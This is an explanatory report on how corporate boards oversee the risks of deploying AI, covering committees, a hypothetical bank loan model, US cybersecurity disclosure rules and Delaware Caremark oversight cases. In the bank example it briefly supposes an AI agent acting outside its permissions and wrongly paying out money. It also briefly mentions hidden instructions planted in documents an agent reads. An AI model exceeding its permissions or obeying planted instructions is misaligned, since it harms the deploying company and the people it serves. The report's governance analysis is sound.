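# What corporate boards need to understand to oversee the risks of deploying AI

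## What a board does, and where AI reaches it

A company's shareholders elect a board of directors to oversee it. The directors appoint the chief executive, whom they can dismiss if things go badly, and approve the company's largest decisions. Executives, known collectively as management, run the company from day to day and report to the board. Companies now use artificial intelligence (AI) to answer customers, write software, detect fraud and screen applications for jobs and loans. Boards now oversee the risk of harm from these systems, along with risks such as bad debts, unsafe products and stolen data, though few directors have worked with the technology.

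Oversight means setting limits on what management may do, obtaining information about what it does, and challenging what it reports. A director who picks the software vendor is managing instead. Directors also provide little oversight when they look at a slide reporting that all is well and ask no questions.

### Part-time directors and their committees

Boards are small. More than half of the boards in the Russell 3000, an index of about 3,000 US-listed companies, have eight to ten directors, according to *Board Practices and Composition in the Russell 3000 and S&P 500* (Tonello, 2025). Ten to twelve is typical in the S&P 500, which tracks about 500 of the largest companies. Most directors have no other job at the company. The chief executive is the only non-independent director on 65% of S&P 500 boards, according to the *2025 U.S. Board Index*, a yearly count by Spencer Stuart, which recruits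 executives and directors.

The role is also part-time. Spencer Stuart lists five board meetings a year at Amazon and at Walmart, six at Alphabet and twelve at Meta. Anderson, Thornton and Daum (2025), in their summary of the same index, report that 59% of newly appointed directors are retired. They also report that 86% of boards limit how many other public companies a director may serve, though most of these limits allow three or four.

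Much of the board's work happens in committees, small groups of directors who meet separately and report back to the full board. Every company in both indexes has an audit committee, which oversees the accounts and the auditors. Nearly all also have a compensation committee, which handles executive pay, and a nominating committee, which looks for new directors and considers which skills the board lacks. Risk committees, which look at dangers across the whole business, are less common. Tonello found them at nearly half of financial companies, and large US bank holding companies must have one, but elsewhere the audit committee usually oversees risk. Technology committees are newer. EY's *7 questions boards should ask about 2026 proxy season* reports that 17% of S&P 500 boards have one, up from 10% in 2018. Most companies have instead added AI and cybersecurity to the duties of an existing committee,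 usually the audit committee, so the directors who oversee AI were often chosen for their knowledge of accounts.

A director who attends six meetings a year cannot watch a system at work. She depends on papers from management, and in a survey by Corporate Board Member, a magazine for directors, 53% said they do not often receive real-time data between meetings. The people who write the papers work for the executives whose performance the papers describe. Even honest reports can be too flattering. A project team may report the measure it has been trying to improve, a manager may cut a caveat to save space, and the board may see a project marked green on a chart without learning that staff argued about it for three months.

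*Implementing AI Governance* (Sandlin, Ludwig and van Giffen, 2025), a guide for the National Association of Corporate Directors, warns against "circular governance", in which the people under oversight dictate its terms. It also questions whether quarterly meetings can keep up with AI, and suggests that some boards ask management for monthly or even fortnightly reports. More frequent reports would help boards keep up, but they would do little about circularity because they would still come from the managers being overseen. To address that, a board needs at least one source of information that does not pass through those managers.

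### The three lines

Many companies meet this need by dividing risk work into three lines. The business units that run a system form the first line and own its risks. Risk and compliance staff form the second and check the business units. Internal audit is the third and checks both. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body, reissued this model in July 2026 in its *Statements of Position*, with boards now the main audience. Of the three lines, internal audit matters most to a director. It makes no management decisions, and Mims (2026) explains in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* that its reporting line to the board lets it raise problems without undue influence.

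The lines are harder to separate in practice. The risk-management writer Norman Marks, in *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function*, complains that the new wording, under which the second line offers "expertise, support, monitoring, and challenge", is broad enough to cover many of a company's departments. An information security team, for instance, both runs controls and advises on them. Marks doubts that the model changes any board decisions.

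That seems too harsh, but the overlap he describes is a real difficulty with AI, because the specialists who set up a model may be the only people in the company able to test it. The labels matter less to a director than who tested the system and whether that person answers to the executive who wanted to launch it.

### A bank buys a loan model

When a bank buys a model to score loan applications, the vendor is the developer, the company that builds the AI system. The bank is the deployer, the company that uses the system in its own operations or products. A company can be both, as the bank would be if it had built the model itself.

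The vendor chose the training data and the outcome the model predicts, such as a default within two years, and the bank can change neither. The bank's head of consumer lending decides whether to use the model, for which loans, where to set the cut-off score and whether a loan officer reviews refusals. Risk and compliance staff test the model on the bank's past applicants, compare its errors across groups, and can object to the launch. Some months later, internal audit checks whether those tests took place and whether anyone acted on the results. If the head of lending wants to go ahead and the head of compliance does not, the chief executive decides.

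The board leaves this work to others and decides how much of the risk the bank will accept. It might rule that no applicant may be refused on the model's output alone, or that a gap in approval rates above a certain size must be reported to the risk committee within a month. It then asks for evidence that the limits are being followed.

Suppose the income data for one district are out of date, and the model turns down people there who would have repaid. This is an AI incident, an event in which an AI system's use causes harm. If a compliance analyst had caught the error before any refusal went out, it would have been a near miss, an event in which the system almost causes harm. The error would not show up in the bank's loan losses, because the applicants it wrongly refused never borrowed. Directors who watched only the default rate would therefore conclude that the model was working well.

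The bank might later let the system request missing documents, order a credit report, send the offer and release the money. The system would then be an agent, an AI system that takes actions through software tools over several steps. A loan officer can still overrule a wrong score, but if an agent wrongly pays out a loan, the bank has to get the money back.

### Who bears the harm

A deployed system can hurt the company itself, its customers and workers, or the wider public. Who it hurts depends more on how the system is used than on the model. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two companies using the same vision model. A hospital uses it to diagnose skin cancer, and if the model is less accurate on darker skin, patients suffer. A retailer uses it to process returned goods, and if fraudsters learn to fool the image check, the retailer loses money. Both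 companies control how they use the model but not how the developer trained it.

A board hears about harm to the company without looking for it, through losses, lawsuits and fines. It hears about harm to customers and workers later and only in part, through complaints, resignations and regulators. The refused applicants in the example may never learn that a model was involved. The board may never hear about harm to the wider public. If twenty banks bought the same loan model, people in the affected district could no longer borrow from any of them, and the shops that depend on their custom would begin to close. Each bank's board would see, at most, a few hundred refusals by its own bank.

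The law makes this worse, or at least does not correct it, because directors owe their duties to the company. A board that reads its duty narrowly will count harm to outsiders only to the extent that it also harms the company. *Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a law article about companies that adopt AI, applies this reasoning to employees. It cites the observation that directors have strong incentives to favor shareholders and only limited ones to favor other groups, and it finds that employees have almost no means of enforcing the duty themselves. This should be even more true of outsiders, since employees at least have contracts and can make themselves heard inside the company.

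The article's conclusion is more hopeful. Company law in Britain, Canada, New Zealand and India gives directors ways to consider employees' interests, and a board that ignores those interests risks the company's reputation and goodwill. Specific laws can also make a company bear an outsider's loss, as anti-discrimination rules do in lending. But concern for its reputation gives a company reason to avoid harm only if people can trace the harm to it, and they probably can't when twenty banks use the same model.

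There is some evidence that companies neglect the public side. Saeri and colleagues searched the public documents of 200 of the world's largest companies for any acknowledgement of 24 AI risks, and compared the results with the judgments of 272 experts. Companies most often acknowledged risks such as discrimination, fraud, loss of privacy, and weapons and cyberattacks. Almost none acknowledged the concentration of power among those who control advanced AI, or the danger of racing to deploy AI at the expense of safety, although the experts rated both among the most severe risks. This fits the argument about duties but does not prove it, because a company may manage a risk that it never mentions in public, and a supermarket chain, for example, could fairly reply that it is not responsible for stopping a race among AI developers.

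### How many companies use AI

The best regular measure of AI use by US businesses comes from the Census Bureau, which asks a large rotating sample of businesses every two weeks whether they have used AI in any business function in the previous two weeks. The latest result, reported by Goldman Sachs economists in December, was 25.0% of US establishments (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*).

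That average is a poor guide to companies with the kind of board described here, because most American businesses are tiny. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged six successive surveys by firm size and got a much higher figure for the largest firms. The figure also varies by sector, as the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) shows for finance.

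| US businesses | Share using AI | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 25.0% | Reported December 2026 | Lichtenberg |
| 250 or more employees | 40.7% | Six-survey average to early October 2026 | Willison |
| 100 to 249 employees | 33.5% | Same | Willison |
| 1 to 4 employees | 23.3% | Same | Willison |
| Finance and insurance, all sizes | 33.9% | Early May 2026 | Census Bureau |

Among firms with 250 or more employees, the share using AI rose from 33% in January 2026 to 42% in August, according to Census figures that Saeri and colleagues cite. Figures from before November 2025 are not comparable, because the Bureau then asked only about AI "in producing goods or services". About 12% of large firms said yes to that question in September 2025. Since October 19, 2026, because of an executive order, the Bureau has asked about "Super Intelligence", with a note that this used to be called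 artificial intelligence. It is hard to tell whether the new name changes anyone's answer.

Other measures are well above the Census figure. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms use AI. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses were paying for an AI product in September, based on payment data from the corporate-card company Ramp. Ramp's customers are not a random sample of American business, and an executive may count uses that a Census respondent would leave out.

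*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, finds that workers sometimes use AI for their tasks when their firm has not formally adopted it. For a director, this matters more than the exact share. The bank's board knows that the loan model exists, but it may not know about the chatbot into which a branch manager pastes applicants' letters. Sandlin and colleagues report a 2025 survey of 211 respondents in which more than 62% said their boards had set aside agenda time for AI, but only 21% said their boards had audited where the company was using it.

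Three questions follow. What do directors need to know about the law and the technology to ask management useful questions and recognize poor answers? How should information about AI systems reach directors, and how much of it should the company disclose to investors? Does board oversight change what companies do with AI, or is it often symbolic, with directors following accepted procedures but never testing what management says?

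## How boards came to oversee cybersecurity

Cybersecurity is the closest precedent for board oversight of AI. In the 1990s most companies left cybersecurity to the IT department, and directors seldom heard about it unless something broke. A US bank's board now approves the security program, hears from the executive in charge and, if the bank is listed, tells investors how it keeps itself informed. Regulators and a few very public failures helped bring about this change, which took about twenty-five years.

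### Bank rules, SEC guidance and two breaches

Bank boards were the first that had to oversee cybersecurity. In 1999 Congress told the bank regulators to set standards for protecting customers' data, and in 2001 the regulators issued guidelines that required each bank's board, or one of its committees, to approve the bank's written security program and oversee how management developed and maintained it. Management had to report to the board or committee at least once a year on matters such as test results, suppliers, security breaches and its response to them. The guidelines also said that people independent of those running the program should carry out or review the tests.

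Most of the guidelines could go into a rule about AI with little rewording. But they covered only customer information, and a yearly report easily becomes a formality. Few companies outside banking were subject to a comparable rule.

For other listed companies, the pressure came from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what they disclose to investors. In October 2011, SEC staff pointed out that no disclosure rule mentioned cybersecurity, but that the general rules on risks and legal proceedings could still oblige a company to disclose a cyberattack or the risk of one. In February 2018, the commissioners issued guidance saying that a company should describe its board's role in overseeing cyber risk if that risk was material to the company. Under US securities law, a fact is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important.

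The breaches that changed what people expected of directors came between the two sets of guidance. In late 2013, thieves used a refrigeration contractor's login to break into the retailer Target's network and stole about 40 million payment card numbers. Security software had raised alerts, but nobody acted on them in time. The chief information officer left in March 2014 and the chief executive in May, though the chief executive was also under pressure over a failing expansion into Canada. Institutional Shareholder Services, which advises large investors on how to vote, recommended voting against seven of the ten directors. Shareholders re-elected all ten, but directors at other companies had seen that a breach could threaten their seats.

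In 2017, attackers took the personal data of about 147 million people from Equifax, a credit-reporting company, through a flaw in its web software. A fix had been available for about two months, and Equifax's security staff had told employees to install it, but no one installed it on the vulnerable system. The chief executive left within three weeks of the company announcing the breach, and in 2019 Equifax agreed to pay at least $575 million to settle with federal and state authorities.

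At both companies, someone had the warning, but it did not reach anyone who would act on it. That was a failure of reporting as much as of technology, and a director with no technical training can ask about reporting. Shareholders who sued directors over later breaches mostly lost in court, so the threat of personal liability probably did less than regulators and lost jobs to make boards oversee cybersecurity.

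### New York tells boards what to do

New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks, insurers and other financial companies licensed in the state, went further than the SEC. Its cybersecurity rule, which took effect in March 2017, required each company to appoint a chief information security officer (CISO) to take responsibility for cybersecurity and report to the board in writing at least once a year. Companies had to tell the department about serious incidents within 72 hours. The board's chair or a senior officer also had to sign a certificate of compliance every year, which probably led signers to ask more questions about what they were certifying.

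The department amended the rule in November 2023, adding duties for the board itself. Directors must now understand cybersecurity well enough to oversee it, though they may rely on advisers. They must regularly review management's reports and confirm that management has given the program enough resources. The CISO must tell the board promptly about significant incidents and other material problems, rather than waiting for the annual report. The company must test its incident response plan every year with the staff and managers who would carry it out. The highest-ranking executive and the CISO must now both sign the certificate, and a company that has not complied must say so in writing and explain how it will fix the problems.

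### What the SEC's 2023 rule requires

In July 2023 the SEC voted three to two to adopt a cybersecurity rule for nearly all listed companies. It requires companies to describe what they do about cybersecurity but, unlike New York's rule, does not tell boards how to oversee it. The SEC rule has two main parts.

Under Item 106 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's list of what companies must disclose outside their financial statements, a company must describe in its annual report how the board oversees cyber risk, name any committee responsible, and explain how the board or committee learns about the risk. It must say which managers or management committees deal with cyber risk, what expertise they have, how they keep track of incidents, and whether they report to the board. It must also describe its processes for finding and managing material cyber risks, including whether it checks its suppliers,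 and say whether any such risk has materially affected the business or is reasonably likely to. A board that did nothing could comply by saying so, but few boards would want to publish that.

Companies use Form 8-K to report important events between their regular reports, and Item 1.05 of the form covers cyber incidents. After an incident, a company must decide without unreasonable delay whether it is material. If it is, the company must file a public report within four business days of that decision. For example, if staff discover on a Monday that someone has copied customer records, and the company decides on Thursday of the following week that the theft is material, the report is due the next Wednesday, sixteen days after the discovery. The report must describe the nature, scope and timing of the incident and its material effects, including those the company reasonably expects. If some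 of this is still unknown, the company says so and amends the report later. It can leave out technical details that would interfere with its response. The US Attorney General can delay publication, initially for up to 30 days, after finding that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety.

Federal bank regulators have a faster rule, which requires banks to tell them about a serious breach within 36 hours, as Pape (2026) notes in *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks*. The regulators have promised, in an unenforceable memo, to tell banks about breaches of the regulators' own systems within 72 hours. With the 36-hour rule, a listed bank in New York may have to meet three deadlines after one attack.

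| Rule | Who hears | What sets the deadline | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal bank regulators | The bank's regulator, in confidence | The bank determines that an incident has seriously disrupted its business, or probably will | 36 hours |
| New York | The state regulator | The company determines that a reportable incident has occurred | 72 hours |
| SEC, Item 1.05 | The public | The company decides that the incident is material | Four business days |

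The SEC's first draft, in March 2022, would have required companies to say whether any director had cybersecurity expertise, name that director and describe the expertise. Commenters said this would push companies to recruit cyber specialists, who were scarce, and that small companies would struggle most. The SEC dropped this requirement, accepting that managers do most of the cybersecurity work, and that directors with broad experience of risk and strategy can oversee them without being specialists, as they do with other technical subjects. It also dropped a requirement to say how often the board discusses cyber risk, which would have been easy to report and fairly revealing.

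### The attempt to undo it

The 2023 rule may not last. In January 2026 the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, announced a review of all of Regulation S-K and invited comments until April 13. He wants companies to disclose only what is material. Another commissioner, Mark Uyeda, suggested simplifying Item 106 so that it would not end up "shaming or indirectly compelling companies to change practices", according to *SEC Soliciting Comments On Potential Deregulation Of Public Company Disclosures* (Wang, 2026). Item 106 can put this kind of pressure on companies, but whether that is a flaw depends on whether one thinks their practices needed changing.

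In a joint letter dated April 10 (American Bankers Association, *Comment on Reforming Regulation S-K*, 2026), five banking and securities associations urged the SEC to rescind both Item 106 and Item 1.05 rather than just simplify them. They had already petitioned against Item 1.05, the incident rule, in May 2025, as SIFMA's *SEC Cyber Disclosure Rule Endangers Victims and Fails to Advance Investor Protections* (2025) announced.

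The associations object that Item 106 singles out one risk when the general rules already require companies to disclose any material risk. They also think it helps attackers, who can learn from an annual report which officers to impersonate. This worry seems overstated, since an attacker can usually find a CISO's name on LinkedIn. Their complaint about boilerplate is harder to dismiss. They say that companies' descriptions of their committees and processes have grown alike, partly because companies copy one another, and that investors learn little from them. The letter gives no figures for this, but the claim is plausible.

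The case against Item 1.05 is mostly about timing. A company may have to disclose an attack while it is still going on and the facts are unclear, which can alert other criminals and help plaintiffs' lawyers and insurers looking for a reason not to pay. The associations also say that criminals have threatened to report victims to the SEC unless they pay a ransom. One gang did file a complaint against the software company MeridianLink in November 2023, though Item 1.05 was not yet in force. The associations add that banks already face at least ten federal requirements to report incidents confidentially. This is a good argument for banks but a weaker one for a retailer such as Target, which has no comparable federal supervisor.

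The associations' letter also argues from filing counts that companies would disclose incidents without a special rule. Reports under Item 1.05 more than halved in 2025, while companies have made about 50 cyber reports since May 2024 under Item 8.01, a voluntary heading for other events. But in May 2024 an SEC official told companies to use Item 1.05 only for material incidents. The figures are what one would expect if companies followed that advice, and they cannot show what companies would disclose if Item 1.05 did not exist.

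The associations want the SEC to rescind Item 106 or, failing that, to narrow it. Their narrower version would still require companies to describe, where material, how the board oversees cyber risk. So even these opponents would accept a brief disclosure about the board, and they object mainly to the detail about management and processes.

Four consumer groups had opposed the banks' earlier petition in the Consumer Reports *Letter in Opposition to the Petition for Rulemaking* (2025). They said the rule was giving investors relevant information after only 18 months in force. Consumer Reports warned that the changes the industry wanted would let companies hide such information from the market, potentially for years. *Banks fight to scrap an SEC cyberattack rule* (Pape, 2026) quotes a related argument that repeal would remove "the mechanism that allows the market to price" a company's handling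 of cyber risk over time.

Investors have mostly defended Regulation S-K as a whole. Americans for Financial Reform's *Letters to the Regulators* (2026) describes a joint letter with 19 unions, investors and public interest groups against weakening it. The Council of Institutional Investors' *SEC Solicitation of Public Comment on Statement on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), on behalf of pension funds and other large investors, argues that long filings are less of a burden on readers now that AI can search them in seconds. It also disagrees with Atkins's definition of a material fact as one that matters to a decision to buy, sell or hold a share. The Council would include decisions on how to vote, which matters for boards because shareholders elect directors. A description of how the board oversees cyber risk may help an investor decide whether to re-elect the head of the audit committee,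 even if it says little about what a share is worth.

The SEC has since proposed changes to other rules. It made four proposals in May, including one to let companies report every six months instead of every quarter and another to withdraw the climate disclosure rules, according to Gibson Dunn's *Key Current Securities and Governance Issues for Boards of Directors* (2026). In September it proposed to abolish the rule that lets shareholders put proposals to a vote in a company's own proxy statement, according to WilmerHale's *SEC Proposes Rescission of Shareholder Proposal Rule and Other Proxy Modernization Amendments* (2026). The SEC's *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026) followed in November and would amend several parts of Regulation S-K, but not Item 106.

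The SEC proposal most likely to affect cybersecurity would "rationalize disclosure practices". Fenwick's *SEC Publishes Spring 2026 Reg Flex Agenda* (2026) lists it as scheduled for October, but it does not seem to have appeared by early December, and both items remain in force. Their opponents still have reason for hope. Commissioner Hester Peirce voted against the 2023 rule and called it a "compliance checklist", and Pape points out that she now belongs to the commission's Republican majority.

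Atkins said in December 2025 that the SEC should not write special disclosure rules for AI, because the general ones suffice. The American Bankers Association and its co-signers cite that decision as a reason to scrap the cybersecurity rules. The SEC probably won't extend Item 106 to AI soon.

### What carries over to AI

Boards can apply the methods of cybersecurity oversight to AI without waiting for a rule. Cybersecurity improved at many companies once one executive had to answer for it, and the same should help with AI. Gibson Dunn suggests that boards ask who is responsible for AI's outputs, what testing the company does, and how staff identify and escalate problems. At the bank that bought a loan model, the head of lending answers for the model's decisions. A second executive, perhaps the chief risk officer, would keep a list of all the bank's AI systems and answer for the testing.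 If the board cannot get one name for each job, it has found a gap in accountability.

That second executive should report directly to the board, as a CISO does in New York, and sometimes meet the directors without the chief executive, so that bad news reaches them unedited.

Incident rehearsals also carry over well. In a cyber rehearsal, managers work through an imaginary attack. The bank could do the same with its loan model, using a scenario in which a compliance analyst finds that the model has been refusing sound applicants in one district for six weeks. Managers would need to answer who can switch the model off, whether the bank can go back to its old scorecard or has deleted it, who identifies the applicants to contact, and whether the bank still holds the data the model used. An hour on these questions can reveal gaps that don't show in a policy document, and directors can watch or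 ask for a frank account afterwards.

Escalation thresholds define how bad a problem must be before staff report it to the next level, and how fast they must do so. They exist because staff under pressure tend to hope that a problem will go away. The bank might decide that an error affecting more than 50 applicants goes to the chief risk officer within a day, and that one affecting more than 500, or any payment by an agent outside its limits, goes to the head of the risk committee within 36 hours. Setting the thresholds before anything goes wrong matters more than the exact numbers. They should also be far below the point at which investors would care, because a board that is told only about material incidents will learn of most of them too late.

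### Where the comparison breaks down

Cybersecurity is designed to stop adversaries. Item 106 defines an incident as an "unauthorized occurrence" that jeopardizes the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a company's information systems or the data in them. The faulty loan model does not meet that definition, because nobody broke in, no data leaked, and the system ran exactly as the bank had authorized. Some AI failures do involve an attacker, as when someone hides instructions in a document that an agent will read, and the CISO's team can deal with those much as it deals with other attacks. The loan model needs people who can check whether its decisions are right, which is a different skill. Its failure is also harder to notice than a ransomware attack, in which the attackers identify themselves to demand payment.

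AI is also harder to find. A company's network has a limited number of entry points, and a central team can watch most of them. AI arrives through the lending department, recruiters, updates to existing software, and branch managers who use chatbots. A CISO may see that staff are sending data to an outside AI service, but cannot tell from network traffic that the head of lending has set the cut-off score too high. An executive in charge of AI therefore depends on the business units for information much more than a CISO does.

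Like AI errors, data breaches can harm people who never chose to deal with the company responsible. Most of Equifax's victims hadn't, because the company got their data from lenders. But every US state now requires companies to tell people when a breach exposes certain kinds of personal data, so victims find out and can complain or sue. No general rule requires companies to tell people when an AI error has affected them. A US lender must give a refused applicant its reasons, but it doesn't have to write again if it later finds that the model was faulty. Disclosure to investors won't fill this gap. Even an exact copy of Item 1.05 for AI would leave out a few hundred wrongly refused loans, because they would make no difference to a large bank's share price.

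Copying the cybersecurity rules for AI would also require a definition of a reportable incident, and there is no agreed one. Even in cybersecurity, the definition is still disputed after a quarter of a century. The SEC counts an event that "jeopardizes" a system, while the bank regulators require "actual harm" to a system or its data, and the American Bankers Association wants the SEC to adopt the narrower test. An AI incident is harder to define because some error is normal. Every loan model refuses some people who would have repaid, and the bank knows that when it buys one. An intrusion is an incident even if it does little damage, but a wrong refusal may fall within the error rate the bank accepted. The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" by its results, such as a death or serious damage to property. That definition would cover harm from a dangerous medical device but miss most AI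 failures in an office.

So a board has to agree with management on its own definition of an incident before the system goes live, while nobody has one to explain away. The bank might count an incident whenever the model's error rate for any group of applicants exceeds the rate the board accepted at launch, or whenever an agent acts outside its permissions and causes a loss. It would also record near misses. Another bank will define incidents differently, and until regulators agree on a definition, nobody will be able to compare the two banks' counts.

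## Directors' legal duty to oversee AI

No general US statute requires a company's board to oversee AI. The duty comes from court rulings about other failures, including contaminated ice cream and an aircraft panel missing its bolts. Most of the important rulings come from Delaware, where about two-thirds of the largest US companies are incorporated. Delaware law governs the duties of those companies' directors, wherever the companies have their offices.

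Delaware directors owe the company a duty of care, which means informing themselves properly before they decide, and a duty of loyalty, which means acting in good faith for the company's benefit. Since 1986 Delaware has allowed companies to write into their charters that directors will not owe damages for breaching the duty of care, and nearly all large companies have done so. A charter cannot excuse a breach of the duty of loyalty. At these companies, a shareholder who wants damages from directors for poor oversight therefore has to show that they were disloyal, because carelessness alone is not enough.

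### Two ways to fail

The doctrine takes its name from Caremark International, a health-care company that paid about $250 million over allegations that it had rewarded doctors for referring patients. Shareholders sued the directors, and in 1996 Chancellor William Allen approved a settlement under which the directors paid nothing. But he wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has a system for bringing legal problems to their attention. Lawyers call a suit for breach of this duty a Caremark claim, and Allen described the theory behind it as "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on (*Duty of Oversight*, 2026).

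Ten years later, in *Stone v. Ritter*, the Delaware Supreme Court adopted Allen's approach and placed it under the duty of loyalty. Directors breach their duty of oversight if they fail altogether to set up a system of reports and controls, or if they set one up and then consciously fail to monitor it, usually by ignoring a "red flag", a warning that the company is breaking the law or heading for serious harm. AmSouth, the bank in the case, had paid $50 million for failing to report suspicious transactions. Its directors won because the bank had a reporting system and nothing showed that they had ignored its warnings.

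Directors are liable for either kind of failure only if they acted in bad faith, meaning they knew they were not doing their job. Gross negligence is not enough, as Justice Morgan Zurn of Delaware explains in the latest major ruling (*In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (2026)), even though Delaware courts define gross negligence in company cases as something close to recklessness. A director who sits through a presentation on the bank's loan model, follows little of it and asks nothing is probably safe from a Caremark claim, unless she knew she was neglecting her duty.

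For two decades, almost every oversight claim against directors failed. *Marchand v. Barnhill* changed that in 2019. Blue Bell Creameries, which makes little besides ice cream, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Its board had no food-safety committee, no regular time for discussing the subject, and no rule requiring managers to pass on bad test results. The company replied that it followed food regulations and that managers told the board about operations in general. The Delaware Supreme Court let the claim proceed, reasoning that food safety was "mission critical" for Blue Bell, so the board had to make a good-faith effort to monitor it directly.

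A board can use the ruling to sort its AI systems by how much board oversight they need. If a consumer bank uses a model to decide most of its loans, a court could well treat the model's compliance with lending law as mission critical, and would expect the board's papers to include reports on it. A court would be unlikely to expect such reports for a tool that summarizes meetings.

In January 2023 the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, extended the duty to executives. McDonald's shareholders had sued its former head of human resources over sexual harassment at the company, and the court held that executives must oversee their own areas and report serious problems upward. Some weeks later the court dismissed the claims against the McDonald's directors, who had responded to the problem. Matera argues in *Algorithmic Oversight* that the extension matters especially for AI, because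 the executives in charge of compliance, technology and data work closer to the systems than the board does. At the bank, the head of lending and the chief risk officer may be more exposed to a Caremark claim than any outside director.

### What a shareholder must plead

Poor oversight harms the company, so the right to sue belongs to the company, and the board normally decides whether it sues. A shareholder who wants to sue on the company's behalf (a derivative suit) must first ask the board to act or show that asking would be futile. To test futility, courts ask whether each director gained personally from the misconduct, faces a substantial likelihood of liability, or lacks independence from someone who gained or faces such liability. The suit can go ahead only if at least one of these is true of at least half the board.

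The shareholder must also plead specific facts before she can question anyone under oath. To find those facts, she can demand certain company records under section 220 of Delaware's corporation law, which the legislature narrowed in 2025. Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) notes that the change makes formal board materials especially important. If a bank's directors discussed the loan model only over dinner, the minutes will contain nothing about it, and a court may infer that they never discussed it.

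### Boeing before and after

Shareholders have brought Caremark claims against Boeing's board twice, with opposite results. In 2018 and 2019, two 737 MAX jets crashed after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down, killing 346 people. In September 2021 the Court of Chancery refused to dismiss the claim over these crashes because, according to Debevoise's summary, the board had no committee responsible for airplane safety and received no regular safety reports. Under a settlement signed that November, the directors' insurers paid Boeing $237.5 million, and Boeing agreed to change how its board worked.

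On January 5, 2024, a door plug, a type of panel, blew off a 737 MAX at 15,000 feet. Boeing workers had removed its four bolts during a rivet repair and never put them back. Nobody on the job that day had experience with door plugs or recorded the removal. Eight people suffered minor injuries. Federal inspectors later identified 97 alleged rule violations at Boeing and its main supplier. Shareholders sued again, arguing that a company that had failed, reformed and failed again should face stiffer liability. Bloomberg Government's *Chancery Faces Boeing Again in ‘Repeat Offender’ Suit* (2026) described this theory before the ruling. Zurn dismissed the case on August 13, 2026.

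| | Before the 737 MAX crashes | Before the door-plug blowout |
|---|---|---|
| Committee for airplane safety | None | Independent directors, who met at least 23 times from January 2022 to July 2024 |
| Safety at board meetings | No regular reports | Discussed at every meeting |
| Serious incidents | No rule that managers tell the board | Report within 24 hours, or as soon as practicable |
| Relevant expertise | No minimum | At least three directors |
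| Chair of the board | The chief executive | A separate chair |
| Result in court | Claim went forward and settled | Claim dismissed |

Because of the reforms, the shareholders could not argue that Boeing had no reporting system, so they had to argue that the directors ignored its reports. They filled 95 pages with updates the board had received on defects, inexperienced workers, lost tools and faulty records. Boeing's lawyers answered that if every problem counts as a red flag, the term becomes meaningless. Zurn largely agreed, and warned that the shareholders' theory could turn thorough reporting "from a best practice into evidence of disloyalty".

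She rejected the alleged red flags for several reasons. The shortage of experienced workers was an ordinary business risk. The board had heard that regulators were taking formal action against Boeing, but the shareholders could not show that directors knew the actions concerned missing records of removed parts. Debris left inside aircraft had nothing to do with the door plug. The shareholders also argued that the board had set production targets that Boeing couldn't meet safely, but the company had postponed those targets by months when problems arose.

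The most troubling evidence concerned "stamping", in which workers certify that they have finished a required step. Managers told the board that false or mistaken stamps remained a problem from 2021 through 2023 and that their efforts had "not yet show[n] meaningful improvement". They had also reported on the causes, new training and better tracking. Zurn considered this a risk that management was working on and that did not require the board to step in.

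Lawyers at Fried Frank think this reading of a red flag is narrower than in other recent cases (Yim, Cohen and colleagues, in *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*). They contrast it with a 2025 ruling on Regions Bank, where the same court let a claim proceed. Regions' directors had learned that the bank's overdraft fees were illegal and took about a year and a half to end them, allegedly while the bank looked for ways to replace the income. The two cases differ more in their facts than in the tone of the rulings. Boeing's directors were trying to fix a problem, however slowly, while Regions' directors had allegedly chosen to let one continue because it was profitable.

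Under the Boeing ruling, directors need not fear that frank reports of an AI model's errors will be used to condemn them, as long as each report also describes who is fixing the problem and how. But the court asked whether the directors were trying and did not require them to succeed, so a board could meet this standard for years with a system whose error rate never falls.

### Business risk and legal compliance

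Two cases about cyberattacks set the strictest limit on Caremark claims. In 2018 the hotel company Marriott discovered that hackers had been inside the reservation system of Starwood, a chain it had bought two years earlier, and had reached the records of hundreds of millions of guests. The Court of Chancery dismissed the shareholders' claim against Marriott's directors in October 2021. The directors had received regular reports on cybersecurity, including Starwood's weaknesses, and management had told them it was addressing these. The shareholders could not identify a law that the directors knew Marriott was breaking.

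The board of SolarWinds, which sells software for managing computer networks, had done less. Russian hackers hid malicious code in an update that went to as many as 18,000 customers. The full board had not discussed cybersecurity in the 26 months before the attack became public, and a committee that received one briefing never passed it on. The court dismissed the claim against SolarWinds' directors too, in September 2022. It held that, without a specific legal obligation, deciding how much to spend on keeping criminals out is a matter of business risk, "the quintessential board function". It added that no Delaware court had held directors liable solely for failing to monitor business risk, though it could imagine liability in an extreme case.

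Directors may take business risks but have no discretion to break the law. Courts draw this line because judges are poorly placed to decide with hindsight whether a risk was sensible. Facebook's parent, Meta, was under a federal order on how it handled users' data, so its directors faced a legal obligation as well as a business risk. A claim over privacy at the company reached trial in July 2025 and settled on the second day.

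Most AI failures look more like SolarWinds. If the loan model's wrongful refusals in one district break no law, a shareholder has almost no chance of holding the directors liable, even if the directors never asked about the model. The case would resemble Regions Bank if compliance staff told the board that the model scores applicants lower for being women, which US lending law forbids, and the directors kept using it because profits were up.

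The doctrine therefore gives directors the least reason to act on harms that no law yet covers, including many of the harms to the wider public. For example, if twenty banks use the same model and a district loses access to credit, each board can call that a business risk. New laws would change this, because each specific duty that legislators or regulators impose on users of AI gives shareholders another legal obligation to cite against directors.

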